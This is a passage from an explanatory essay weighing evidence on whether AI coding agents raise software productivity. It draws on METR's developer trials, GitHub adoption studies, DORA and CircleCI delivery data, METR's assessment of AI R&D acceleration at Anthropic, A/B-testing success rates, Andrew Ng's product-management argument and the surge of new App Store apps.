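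Developers may also have been slower with AI because they did more work, writing 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work. If the extra lines were useful tests or improvements, the 19% slowdown overstates the loss. But developers who said their tasks had grown in scope slowed down less than the others, the opposite of what we would expect if extra work caused the slowdown. If the extra lines were just a wordier way of doing the same thing, they add to the code someone has to maintain.

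### The repeat trial and the missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 repositories. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why they no longer trust the design. Its results were:

| Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
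|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The change among returning developers suggests that AI had become more useful to them, though the interval still includes zero effect. The smaller estimated benefit among new developers is harder to explain, because some of them worked on smaller and newer projects, where METR's account of the first trial would predict a larger benefit.

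METR (2026) regards the second trial's estimates as a likely lower bound on the true speed-up because the trial tended to miss the people and tasks that would benefit most from AI. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so they did not know how much time to report.

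METR thinks the bias is limited because most tasks and developers were unaffected, but a few missing tasks can change the result a lot. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take 2 hours by hand and 1.9 hours with AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. If she submits only the first nine, the trial would show a saving of 5%. Over all ten, AI cuts her total time from 38 hours to 19.1, a saving of about 50%. Even with all ten tasks, METR's statistical method would show a saving of only about 24%, because it gives equal weight to each task's percentage change.

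In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026) made a rough estimate of the time AI would save if the missing tasks and developers were included. TFD found that AI saved 6% of the time across the whole sample, 12% on tasks where developers had expected to save at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who gained most. Assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled the upper end of the sample, TFD estimated a saving of about 20%. That is a reasonable guess if the missing tasks resemble those developers submitted, but far too low if many of them were 20-hour jobs that an agent could do in two hours.

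### Trials with 2026 models

Most published trials are now out of date. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* points out that studies such as Peng's and Cui's tested autocomplete or chat tools. METR's first group had Cursor's agent mode, but with models far weaker than those of late 2026.

One way to keep developers in a trial is to let them all use AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes (further trains) an AI model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

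This gain comes on top of any speed-up from Opus 4.6, so the total speed-up over working without AI could be considerably larger than 1.8. But the study was a pilot with one task, which suits AI well because it is easy to check whether the program has become faster. The participants also did not have to decide whether the program was worth speeding up.

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a larger trial among scientists who write code to analyse data. Lyttelton and colleagues gave 400 randomly chosen social scientists access to Claude Code and surveyed them and a control group for six months. Those with access started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but did not submit or post more papers.

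The lack of an increase in papers suggests that some step after coding limits output, but there are two other explanations. Six months is a short time to finish a paper. The two groups also worked in similar ways, with 42% of those with access using AI for data analysis, compared with 35% of the control group. The trial therefore measures the effect of being offered an agent for two months, and regular use could have a much larger effect. Still, the agent was Anthropic's own product, so the company had no obvious interest in finding no increase in papers.

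### Felt speed and useful speed

Because trials are so difficult to run, many recent estimates rely on self-reports. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, 87 of them software engineers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. But when METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording.

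Respondents could have given both answers honestly. If a researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of two days, she has saved a lot of time on that task, but the dashboard may add little value if she wouldn't have bothered to build it by hand. Amdahl's law gives another reason for the gap, since coding is only part of the job. If coding was half the job and became three times as fast, total output would rise 1.5-fold, within the range respondents gave for value. If coding was a fifth of the job, output would rise only 1.15-fold, and their estimates of value would be too high unless AI also helped with the rest of the work.

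The reported gains may well be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR closely examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial.

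Records of actual work avoid some of these problems. Deng took 5,305 Claude Code sessions from seven METR staff in January 2026 and had an AI model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same successful work. The estimates ranged from 1.5 to 13 times the time people actually spent. Deng treats these figures as a soft upper bound. The model usually gave longer estimates than people did for the same sessions, and the records leave out work done without Claude Code. Staff also used AI for work they would otherwise have skipped, including about three and a half of eight sampled pull requests.

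The person with the largest saving ran more than two agents at once on average. METR's developer trials timed one task at a time, so they may have missed one of the main ways agents save time. Epoch AI applied Deng's method to the public code of OpenAI's Codex and found that on a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced work that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. These estimates were also made by AI, and they depend on the code being worth writing.

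### What timing a task leaves out

METR's trial timed developers on tasks they had chosen themselves. The tasks were therefore at least worth doing to someone, but the trial could not show whether AI would have led the developers to choose better or worse ones. In the second trial, some developers said they now attempted different kinds of tasks because they had agents. Comparing times on a fixed list of tasks can't measure the value of that change.

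The trials also stop timing when the change is finished. A trial would record an early finish for the developer who stored every date for the help-desk button in the server's local time, and the problem would appear only when someone moved the servers. Strict review in METR's first trial made such shortcuts less likely, and developers submitted code of similar quality with and without AI. In the second trial, some developers reported differences in code quality and in how many tests and how much documentation they wrote.

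METR also timed the person making the change but not the colleague who reviewed it. If AI saves a developer an hour but adds an hour to the colleague's review, the trial shows a gain even though the team has saved no time. Data on whole companies can capture this. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) estimates that coding agents increased lines of code by 30% across 718 firms, but its data rule out a rise of more than 12% in the work those firms completed.

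## From code written to software released

Individual developers show a gap between code and finished work similar to the one in the firms Chen and Stratton studied. Demirer and colleagues measured output at six points between a line of code and a release, so their data give some idea of where the gain from AI disappears.

### How the GitHub study works

Demirer and colleagues worked out when each of more than 100,000 developers started using a particular AI tool. They identified autocomplete users from confidential Microsoft records of people who subscribed to Copilot in 2022, when it offered only autocomplete. Other tools leave traces in public code. Claude Code, for example, reads instructions from a file named CLAUDE.md, so the researchers counted a developer as an adopter from the day she first committed one.

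A before-and-after comparison would exaggerate the effect, because people often pick up a new tool just as they start a busy period. Demirer and colleagues therefore paired each adopter with a developer who never adopted the tool, had been about as active over the previous 12 weeks, and opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. They went back a year because many developers in 2025 were using AI privately, and comparing adopters with them would hide part of the effect. Developers who did avoid AI in 2025 may also have been less active overall.

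The main estimates cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the novelty has worn off. In the first week with an agent, developers made about three and a half times as many commits as usual. Before adoption, the two groups' output moved in parallel on every measure.

As a placebo test, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two tools without AI: GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, and Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. Both showed a large jump in commits at adoption that soon faded. The long-run estimate was 14% for GitHub Pro, which they treat as no effect, and 23% for Docker, though Docker may itself make people more productive. Supervised agents raised commits by 109%, so busy periods could explain perhaps a fifth of that increase.

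The timing also suggests that the tools caused the gain. Among people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the gain fell and then levelled off under the models Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. A burst of enthusiasm at adoption would not produce a second rise more than eight months later.

### Where the gain goes

Commits rose by about 40% with autocomplete, 140% once supervised agents are added and 180% with autonomous agents as well. The number of projects people worked on rose by only about 50%, and releases by 30%:

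| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Files | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | no estimate | +30% |

The sums combine different people in different years, since the autocomplete users adopted it in 2022 and the agent users in 2025. Autonomous agents have no separate release figure because they cannot publish a release themselves, so the 180% rise in commits and the 30% rise in releases are not quite comparable. Without autonomous agents, commits would rise by about 145%.

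These figures are also averages of each developer's percentage change, so a developer who goes from one commit a week to two (100%) counts as much as one who goes from 100 to 110 (10%). Their average gain is 55%, but their combined commits rise only 11%. This matters because supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter. Weighting the four quarters by their previous output gives a gain of about 70% in total commits, compared with the average of 109%.

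### What an elasticity of 0.25 means

Demirer and colleagues fitted their model of production in layers to the autocomplete results alone, because autocomplete helps with only one layer, writing lines. They took the 228% rise in lines as given and looked for the values of θ (how much each layer depends on the one below) and σ (the elasticity of substitution) that best reproduced the five smaller gains above it. The best fit was θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25. Here is what their formula gives with those values, next to what they measured:

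| Gain in | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, model | Supervised agents, measured | Supervised agents, model if they only wrote lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 51% | 54% | 187% | 58% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 109% | 32% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 65% | 20% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% | 26% | 13% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 20% | 9% |

With these values, an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by 9.4%, and the gain from autocomplete is already 9.1%. If the model is right, writing lines faster could barely have increased these developers' releases any further after 2022. Supervised agents nevertheless raised releases by 20%, about twice the model's maximum for a tool that only writes lines. The obvious explanation is that agents also help people assemble files, commits and pull requests. The results therefore suggest both that the bottleneck was tight and that AI had begun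 to loosen it by 2025.

The 0.25 estimate is much less certain than the fading of the gains. Demirer and colleagues fitted two numbers to five data points, assuming that θ and σ are the same for every layer, and they call the result suggestive. If the layers are complements, each one should absorb a smaller share of the remaining gain than the one before. For autocomplete, the shares measured in logarithms are 65%, 25%, 66%, −22% and 24%, which do not decline steadily. The last three gains (11%, 14% and 10%) are too close to tell apart, given their margins of error.

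Most of the evidence for a low σ therefore comes from the drop between lines and files, and lines are the least reliable measure. Before adopting autocomplete, developers in the sample changed a mean of about 42,000 lines a week, but the median was about 2,200. Nobody types 42,000 lines in a week, so some of these changes must be copied or generated files.

AI also tends to write wordier code. If half the lines written with autocomplete were padding, the real gain in lines would be 64%, and a model with σ = 1 and θ = 0.72 would predict gains of 43%, 29%, 20%, 14% and 10% at the later layers. These predictions fit nearly as well, and with σ = 1 there is no ceiling. Demirer and colleagues reply that padding should not affect autocomplete, since developers accept or reject each suggestion. But a developer can easily accept a suggestion that is longer than necessary.

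Padding cannot explain why the gain keeps shrinking after the commit stage, because a padded commit still counts as one commit. Splitting the same work into more commits or pull requests cannot explain it either, because that would make the later gains look larger, and the average commit did not get smaller. For supervised agents, it seems to have become about four times as long, since lines rose 8.4-fold and commits 2.1-fold.

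Some other studies measure only the start of the process. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), the number of characters developers typed rose by 587 a month among AI users and by 75 among others. Typing is a weak measure of how much software gets released, especially since agents are meant to save typing.

### Other reasons for releases to lag

Counting releases gives a release with one small fix the same weight as one with twenty new features. (Demirer and colleagues describe the outcome in a footnote as a yes-or-no indicator, but their estimates use the number of releases per week.) A team that releases on a fixed monthly schedule will show no gain, however much it adds to each version. If pull requests rise by 65% and releases by 20%, the average release could contain nearly 40% more changes. Some of the apparent bottleneck may therefore be due to fixed release schedules.

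Releases also take time. The estimated gains in code rise sharply as soon as people adopt an agent, while the estimated gain in releases grows gradually over the 30 weeks, so a longer study might find a larger gain in releases.

The choice of developers also affects the comparison. To calculate a percentage change in releases, Demirer and colleagues had to drop anyone who had published none in the weeks before adoption, which left roughly 14,000 of the 121,000 agent users. This excludes everyone who published for the first time because an agent made the project possible, and the effort of coding probably mattered most to them. The figures for lines and for releases therefore describe different groups, and the people who already published releases were probably busier developers, who gain less from AI. But the gain shrinks from lines to releases in a similar way among more and less active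 developers, so the difference between the groups can't be the whole explanation.

The 20% for supervised agents also combines very different results for different tools. Releases rose by 29% among people who adopted Claude Code, but by 1% among users of GitHub's supervised agent (with a standard error of eight percentage points) and 0.2% among users of OpenAI's Codex (with a standard error of four points). Claude Code may be better, but Demirer and colleagues suggest that its adopters may also have been more sophisticated programmers.

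Self-selection could still explain part of the gains, despite the flat trends. The median Claude Code adopter was already changing about 1,600 lines a week before adopting it, compared with about 470 for the matched developers. Developers might also adopt an agent because they are about to start a large project. This would exaggerate the gains at every stage, so it casts more doubt on their size than on the way they shrink from one stage to the next.

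Demirer and colleagues could see only public projects, so their study leaves out most commercial software. A check against GitHub's internal data showed that public projects reveal just 24% of the people who used GitHub's autonomous agent in November 2025. Those people did 73% of their agent work in public, so the study captures most of what its own subjects did. The other 76% of users probably include most people who write software for an employer. Their gains might shrink more between writing code and releasing it, because paying customers depend on the old version. They might also shrink less, because a company can hire people to test and release software, whereas an open-source volunteer may not want to publish more often.

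The data are also old by the standards of this technology. The last developers in the sample adopted their tools in December 2025, and the activity records end in March 2026. The estimates for week 21 and later include only people who adopted by about early November 2025. The sharp rise after Opus 4.5 suggests the gain in commits would be larger with the models of late 2026. Whether the gain in releases has also grown depends on how much of the later stages those models have taken over. Demirer and colleagues expect such a shift to narrow the gap.

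Even with these doubts, a 20% to 30% rise in releases is hard to explain if coding was never a constraint, but it is far too small to suggest that coding was the only one. For people who already published open-source software in 2025, the evidence best fits a constraint that had mostly moved to stages after coding.

### Teams and companies

DORA, a research programme at Google, runs the best-known survey of how organisations deliver software. The survey measures throughput, roughly how quickly and how often changes go live, and instability, how often those changes fail or need unplanned repairs. In DORA's 2024 data, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% less throughput and 7.2% less stability, according to the *AI Impact Brief*, a marketing page.

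In the 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025, *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*), 90% of respondents used AI at work, for a median of two hours a day. The analyst firm RedMonk (2025) reports that AI use was associated with higher throughput, the reverse of the year before, but still with more instability. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that this was no surprise, because teams feel pressure to move faster and "stability kind of comes second".

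Throughput is closer than commits to what users receive, so the reversal suggests that more of the gain in coding was reaching released software. But a survey can't show that AI was the cause. Better-run teams may have adopted it more heavily, and the 2025 respondents may not be comparable with those from 2024.

Larger code changes are a plausible reason for the instability. The *AI Impact Brief* quotes Laura Tacho, who argues that the risk comes more from the size of changes than from bad code. When a team releases more code at once, more can go wrong and faults are harder to find. The much longer commits in the GitHub data fit this explanation.

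*The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a blog post about DORA's 2026 report on the return from AI investment, reports that incidents per pull request rose 242% and monthly incidents rose nearly 60%. These two figures can't describe the same teams unless the number of pull requests fell by more than half, which would be very strange when AI was producing so many of them. The post also mentions that the share of changes that fail rises from 5% to 6% in the report's model. At those rates, a team that went from 100 changes a month to 110 would see its successful changes rise from 95 to about 103, though it would have to spend more time on repairs.

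Harvey and DeBellis summarise the 2025 results by calling AI an amplifier that helps strong teams and worsens the problems of struggling ones. The survey sorted teams into seven types, one of which DORA named "The Legacy Bottleneck", according to RedMonk. The amplifier idea fits the bottleneck argument well, since a team with good automated tests can absorb more code. However, it would also fit if strong teams were pulling ahead anyway.

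CircleCI's data show a similar spread. The company sells tools that automatically test and release software, so it profits if customers believe that delivery, rather than coding, is their problem. daily.dev's *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery* summarises CircleCI's analysis of more than 28 million automated runs. Average throughput rose by 59% in a year, but the top 5% of teams accounted for most of the gain. The median team's activity on feature branches, where developers keep unfinished work, rose by 15%.

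The number of automated runs can increase without more releases, because an agent that tests its work ten times may create ten runs. Still, if a small group of teams did release much more software, the others may be limited by how they work, which is easier to change than a limit inherent in software.

### Anthropic's research

The best evidence that faster coding can lead to faster progress comes from Anthropic, a company that makes AI models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of work inside the company, with about fifteen interviews and access to internal data. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR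 Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

The estimate relies partly on an index that Anthropic uses to track its models' benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

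Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could see a single jump instead of a faster trend. That interpretation is much harder to defend when the unreleased models are included.

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

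The public version omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying it could help competitors. The omissions include the details about bottlenecks and the reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration, so outsiders have to trust METR on the points that matter most for the argument about coding speed.

### How much of that is coding speed

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, and that the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Here too, the gain is smaller when measured by output or overall progress. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that when Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much AI had raised their output, the median answer was about fourfold.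 METR estimates a gain of about twofold in overall progress.

In Kwa's model, eight times as much code leads to a 2.8-fold gain in research output per person from coding alone, although others at METR disagree with the model. The gain falls to about twofold if Claude's code is nearly twice as wordy as human code and AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code.

Research at Anthropic requires computing power for experiments as well as people's time, and writing code faster does not add computing power. Kwa borrows a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that raises the gain in labour to the power of 0.55. Under this formula, a 2.8-fold gain per researcher speeds up research and development 1.77-fold, and a twofold gain speeds it up 1.46-fold. If AI caused 80% of a doubling in the pace of progress, it made progress about 1.8 times as fast. On these assumptions, faster coding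 could explain a little more than half of AI's contribution or nearly all of it, depending on how much of the code is padding.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks the researchers must have sped up much more than this. Models improve partly through research and partly because companies train them with more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, research has to speed up two- to threefold to double overall progress. Cotra also assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally to research, so labour has to speed up by the square of that, about four- to ninefold. Her best guess for late 2026 is about tenfold, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

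Under Cotra's assumptions, a 2.8-fold gain from coding would speed up research about 1.7-fold and overall progress by perhaps 35% to 45%. That is around half of AI's estimated contribution. The rest would have to come from help with other work, such as designing experiments and interpreting results. Both calculations use code output from the spring, and output has probably grown since.

Kwa's reasoning also suggests that coding and other work are less rigid complements at Anthropic than on GitHub. With σ at 0.3, researchers could produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding 114 times as fast, and they would now spend 3.5% of their time coding. Kwa finds this implausible and concludes that σ is at least 0.5. The comparison with GitHub is rough because the two elasticities cover different kinds of work. It also relies on Kwa's assumption that researchers divide their time sensibly,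 and σ could be lower if they write extra code because it has become fun.

Much faster coding can substantially speed up an organisation's progress, even while people still make the important decisions. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. According to Kwa, Anthropic said in April 2026 that the acceleration was concentrated in engineering rather than research judgement. If judgement had strictly limited progress, faster engineering should have achieved very little.

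But Anthropic's researchers have several advantages over most software teams. They can run a model on a benchmark to see whether a change improved its score, which automates much of the checking. They can test many ideas at once if they have enough computing power. They can discard much of the code for an experiment when the experiment ends, which avoids years of maintenance. The engineers use the tools they build, and they don't have to persuade customers to adopt a new training method.

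The help-desk button has none of these advantages. A developer at a company like Jitbit can test whether it hides a ticket until the right date, but she can't use a benchmark to find out whether clients need it. She has to release it and see who uses it. If even a few clients do, the company has to keep it working.

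## Whether more software means more useful software

Companies with enough users can test whether a feature works before they commit to keeping it. In an A/B test, a program randomly assigns each user to a group that gets the feature or a group that doesn't, and the user stays in that group on every visit. The company then compares the two groups on a measure it chose in advance, such as the share of users who come back the next week. Because assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck almost certainly comes from the feature.

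Simply watching who uses a feature can be misleading. *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of Kohavi, Tang and Xu's textbook on these experiments, gives an example from Microsoft's Office 365. Customers who saw more error messages and crashes were less likely to cancel their subscriptions, but only because heavy users both see more errors and cancel less.

Their main example comes from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. In 2012 an employee suggested lengthening ad headlines by adding the first line of the text below them. The idea had a low priority and sat in the backlog for more than six months, until a developer tried it because it was easy to code. It raised revenue by 12%, or more than $100 million a year in the United States alone, without significantly harming measures of user experience.

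The coding took a few days. The delay came because nobody could tell this idea apart from the hundreds of others. If all of them could have been built with almost no effort, nobody would have needed to pick the right one, so the delay is weaker evidence than it seems that coding was never the constraint.

### How often ideas work

Most ideas do much worse than that one. The figures below for Microsoft, Slack, Bing and Google come from Kohavi, Tang and Xu, who ran experiments at Microsoft, Google and LinkedIn. The Booking.com, Netflix and Google Ads figures come from GrowthBook's *Designing AB Testing Experiments for Long Term Growth*, a blog post by a company that sells testing software. The Airbnb figure comes from Lenny Distilled, a digest of podcast interviews.

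| Company | Share that succeeded | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | The idea improved the measure it was meant to improve |
| Slack | about 30% | A positive result in an experiment on making money |
| Bing and Google | 10–20% | An improvement on certain measures |
| Booking.com, Netflix and Google Ads | 10% | An experiment the company counted as a success |
| Airbnb | 8% | A positive test result |

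*A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) reports success rates from about 8% to 33% for ideas tested in A/B experiments, with a median of 10%. The people who proposed these ideas worked on the products full-time and presumably expected each idea to help, so they were wrong between about two-thirds and nine-tenths of the time.

The lowest success rates come from products that companies had been improving for years, where the easy gains had gone, so they don't show that nine-tenths of all new software is useless. The measures are also short-term and partial. Bing could raise its revenue for a while by covering its pages with ads, which is why it weighs revenue against signs that users are giving up. Conversely, a feature that a few customers badly need may hardly change an average. Kohavi and Chen add that people often confuse ideas with experiments. If a team tests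 three versions of one idea and only the third succeeds, its success rate is one in three for experiments but 100% for ideas.

A low success rate also makes a positive result less trustworthy. With the usual statistical settings, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a feature that works and a 2.5% chance of showing an improvement from a feature that does nothing. Suppose a company tests 1,000 features, of which 100 work. It will detect about 80 of them, but about 22 of the 900 that do nothing will also look like improvements, so about 22% of its apparent successes will be false. If a third of the features worked, about 6% would be false. A company that uses coding agents to try weaker ideas will therefore keep more features that do nothing.

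### When trying more ideas can replace choosing better ones

Suppose a company tries twenty ideas a year and one in five succeeds. It could get more successes by trying more ideas, which faster coding makes possible, or by choosing better ones, which takes product judgement:

| Approach | Ideas tested | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Twice as many ideas | 40 | 8 | 32 |
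| Twice the success rate | 20 | 8 | 12 |

Both changes give eight successes, but trying twice as many ideas takes twice as many tests and leaves 32 failures instead of 12. If the company deletes its failures, the extra ones do little harm beyond the added testing and some annoyance for the users who saw them. If it keeps them, it has to maintain 40 features to get the benefit of eight.

The table assumes that the extra twenty ideas are as good as the original twenty, which depends on how well people can rank ideas in advance. If they rank well, they have already tried the best ones, and the next twenty may produce only one or two successes. If their ranking is little better than chance, the next twenty will be about as good as the first. So the evidence that experts misjudge ideas partly supports faster coding, because a company that can't tell which ideas are good gains more from trying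 all of them.

*Towards Continuous Compounding Effects and Agile Practices in Educational Experimentation* (2021) reports no strong correlation between how much effort an idea takes to code and how valuable it is. Small changes to Google's colour scheme, for example, were worth over $200 million a year. If that holds generally, the ideas companies skipped because they would take too long to build may have been as good, on average, as the ones they tried.

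Faster coding helps only if the company can test the extra ideas, though. Suppose it can run five tests at a time. If each test takes two weeks, it can test 130 ideas a year, and an AI tool that lets it build that many would raise its yearly successes from four to 26. If each test takes three months, it can test only 20 ideas a year, which it already does. Faster coding would then produce no more successes, and the company would need quicker tests or better ideas.

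Many products are in this slower position. According to Lenny Distilled, Kohavi advises starting experiments once a product has tens of thousands of users. Suppose a help-desk company has 2,000 clients, 5% of whom cancel each quarter, and wants to know whether the button that hides tickets reduces cancellations. Each client's staff share a list of tickets, so the company has to test by client, giving the button to 1,000 clients and not to the other 1,000. With groups that small, the test could reliably detect an effect only if the button roughly halved cancellations. Detecting a fall from 5% to 4.5% would require about 28,000 clients in each group.

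A coding agent can build the button in an hour, but the company would still need another 54,000 clients to test whether it reduces cancellations. Measuring clicks would be quicker, but people may click the button and be just as likely to cancel, so the company has to rely mostly on judgement.

### Andrew Ng's product management bottleneck

In *How to Get Through the Product Management Bottleneck*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng argues that product management, the work of deciding what to build, is now the bottleneck, especially in early-stage projects. He compares coding agents to the typewriter, which made writing easier and left people stuck on what to write.

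Ng limits the claim to early projects because he thinks AI speeds up coding most there. In *Lecture 8*, slides for a Stanford course, he puts the speed-up at tenfold for prototypes but perhaps only 50% for writing and maintaining production software, the kind that customers rely on. If he is right, coding could still be the constraint for many established products.

Ng's evidence for the shift is how teams are staffed. In *AI Product Managers Will Be in Demand*, he put the typical ratio at four to ten engineers for each product manager. By April 2026, in *AI-Native Software Development Needs Generalists*, he reported that some teams were moving from about eight engineers per product manager to as few as one. A falling ratio is what we would expect if product decisions had become the slower stage. If eight engineers used to keep one product manager busy, and AI makes each engineer eight times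 as fast, one engineer is now enough. But these are Ng's impressions of teams he knows, and he doesn't say how many teams have changed or whether they now make better products.

The fastest teams Ng sees have engineers who also make product decisions. This would ease the bottleneck, just as turning idle coders into reviewers would, if engineers are good at making those decisions. Ng also describes teams that can build something in a day and then wait a week for the legal department, and a marketing group that couldn't keep up with the features it had to explain. A company can't solve those delays by hiring product managers.

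Ng's main remedy is for product managers who understand users well to decide quickly, by gut. He describes a debate in his own team about which of four features users would prefer, in which a survey of about 1,000 people contradicted his view. He recommends using such results to correct one's understanding of users and then deciding from that understanding, rather than simply building what the survey favoured, because surveys can be flawed and waiting for one before every decision is slow.

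The published success rates cast doubt on this advice. At the companies that measured, experienced people were usually wrong about their own ideas, and many would not have known it without a test. Ng thinks product managers with a good feel for users are right a lot of the time, but he offers no measurements, and in his own example he was wrong. But the low rates come from mature products with millions of users, while Ng is mostly advising small teams with too few users to run a proper test. For those teams, the realistic alternative to gut feeling may be a slow decision that is no better. Ng accepts that automated experiments do better when a system has to make a huge number of choices, such as which ads to show.

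A wrong gut decision also does much less harm if the team can discard the result the next day. Ng's slides advise students to try more ideas: "build 20 prototypes to see what works". This strategy works if real users respond quickly to the prototypes, but not if each one needs months of use before anyone can tell. Ng's bottleneck is therefore real where mistakes are slow or expensive to discover, but elsewhere a company may run short of tests before it runs short of judgement.

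### More apps, but no more use

App stores show what happens when many people try more ideas at once. Besides their GitHub data, Demirer and colleagues studied four marketplaces: Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store (for browser extensions) and SourceForge (an older site for desktop software). They used repeated snapshots because a count of today's apps would miss those the stores had removed. They left out apps from very large companies such as Apple and Google.

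The study added up the use of each month's new apps over their first three months. For apps in Apple's store, it used the number of ratings because Apple does not publish downloads.

| Store | New apps per month | Total early use of new apps | Share with almost no audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| App Store | 30,000–50,000 from 2023 to early 2025, about 100,000 in April 2026 | Roughly stable | Up from 79% to 86% (under 10 ratings) |
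| Google Play | 42,000 in January 2025, about 60,000 in spring 2026 | Roughly stable | Up slightly (under 100 downloads) |
| Chrome Web Store | About 5,000 in 2023, about 13,000 in spring 2026 | Falling, as before | Up from 18% to 31% (under 10 downloads) |
| SourceForge | No acceleration | No estimate | No estimate |

The rise on Google Play followed a long decline from over 120,000 new apps a month in 2020. Growth on Chrome began in 2024, before coding agents. Growth on the App Store has the clearest link to agents, since it began in 2025 and sped up in 2026 as the tools improved.

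Estimates from the research firm Sensor Tower show a similar pattern. The number of new App Store apps rose 84% in a year to 235,800 in the first quarter of 2026, The Information reports. In the first half of the year it doubled to about 560,000, but downloads grew by only 2%, after 3% in 2025, according to MacStories' *App Store Chaos* (2026). Sensor Tower has no direct access to Apple's data, and a rival firm, Appfigures, put the first-quarter rise at 60%. Sensor Tower's download figures also cover all apps, old and new, whereas Demirer and colleagues looked only at new ones. Both measures are nearly flat, so it is less likely that either result is a quirk of the method.

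Coding speed alone does not explain how many apps people release. Sensor Tower's figures show that the number of new apps fell by 48% between 2016 and 2024, though programming certainly did not become twice as hard. People may have stopped expecting to make money from apps, or the obvious ideas may have run out. But new apps are now on course to pass the 2016 record of 890,000 in a year, and it is hard to see why so many people would start publishing at the same time unless the effort of coding had been holding them back.

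Demirer and colleagues argue that the extra apps have not benefited consumers much. Total early use did not rise, as it should have if there had been new hits or many small apps with a loyal following. They also rule out the possibility that the apps helped by matching people's tastes more closely without raising total use, because a growing share of new apps failed to reach even a small audience.

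The number of successful apps can rise even when a larger share of apps fail. On the App Store, the share of new apps that reached ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%. If the number of new apps grew by 84% over the same period, the number that reached ten ratings grew by about 23%. This calculation is rough because it combines two sources that cover slightly different months, and ten ratings is a very small audience. Still, some people may have found an app that suits them better.

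### Why use has not kept up

Low quality is the most common explanation. TechSpot (2026) describes most of the new apps as low-quality, with many copies of established apps and many publishers who have little or no coding experience. *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* (2026), however, written for the app review site MacStories after the first quarter, reported a flood of new apps from developers seeking reviews but no meaningful decline in the mix of quality. By the summer, MacStories was calling many of the new apps mediocre, though it still expected to find "hidden gems" among them. Reviewers see only the apps that developers send them, which are probably better than average.

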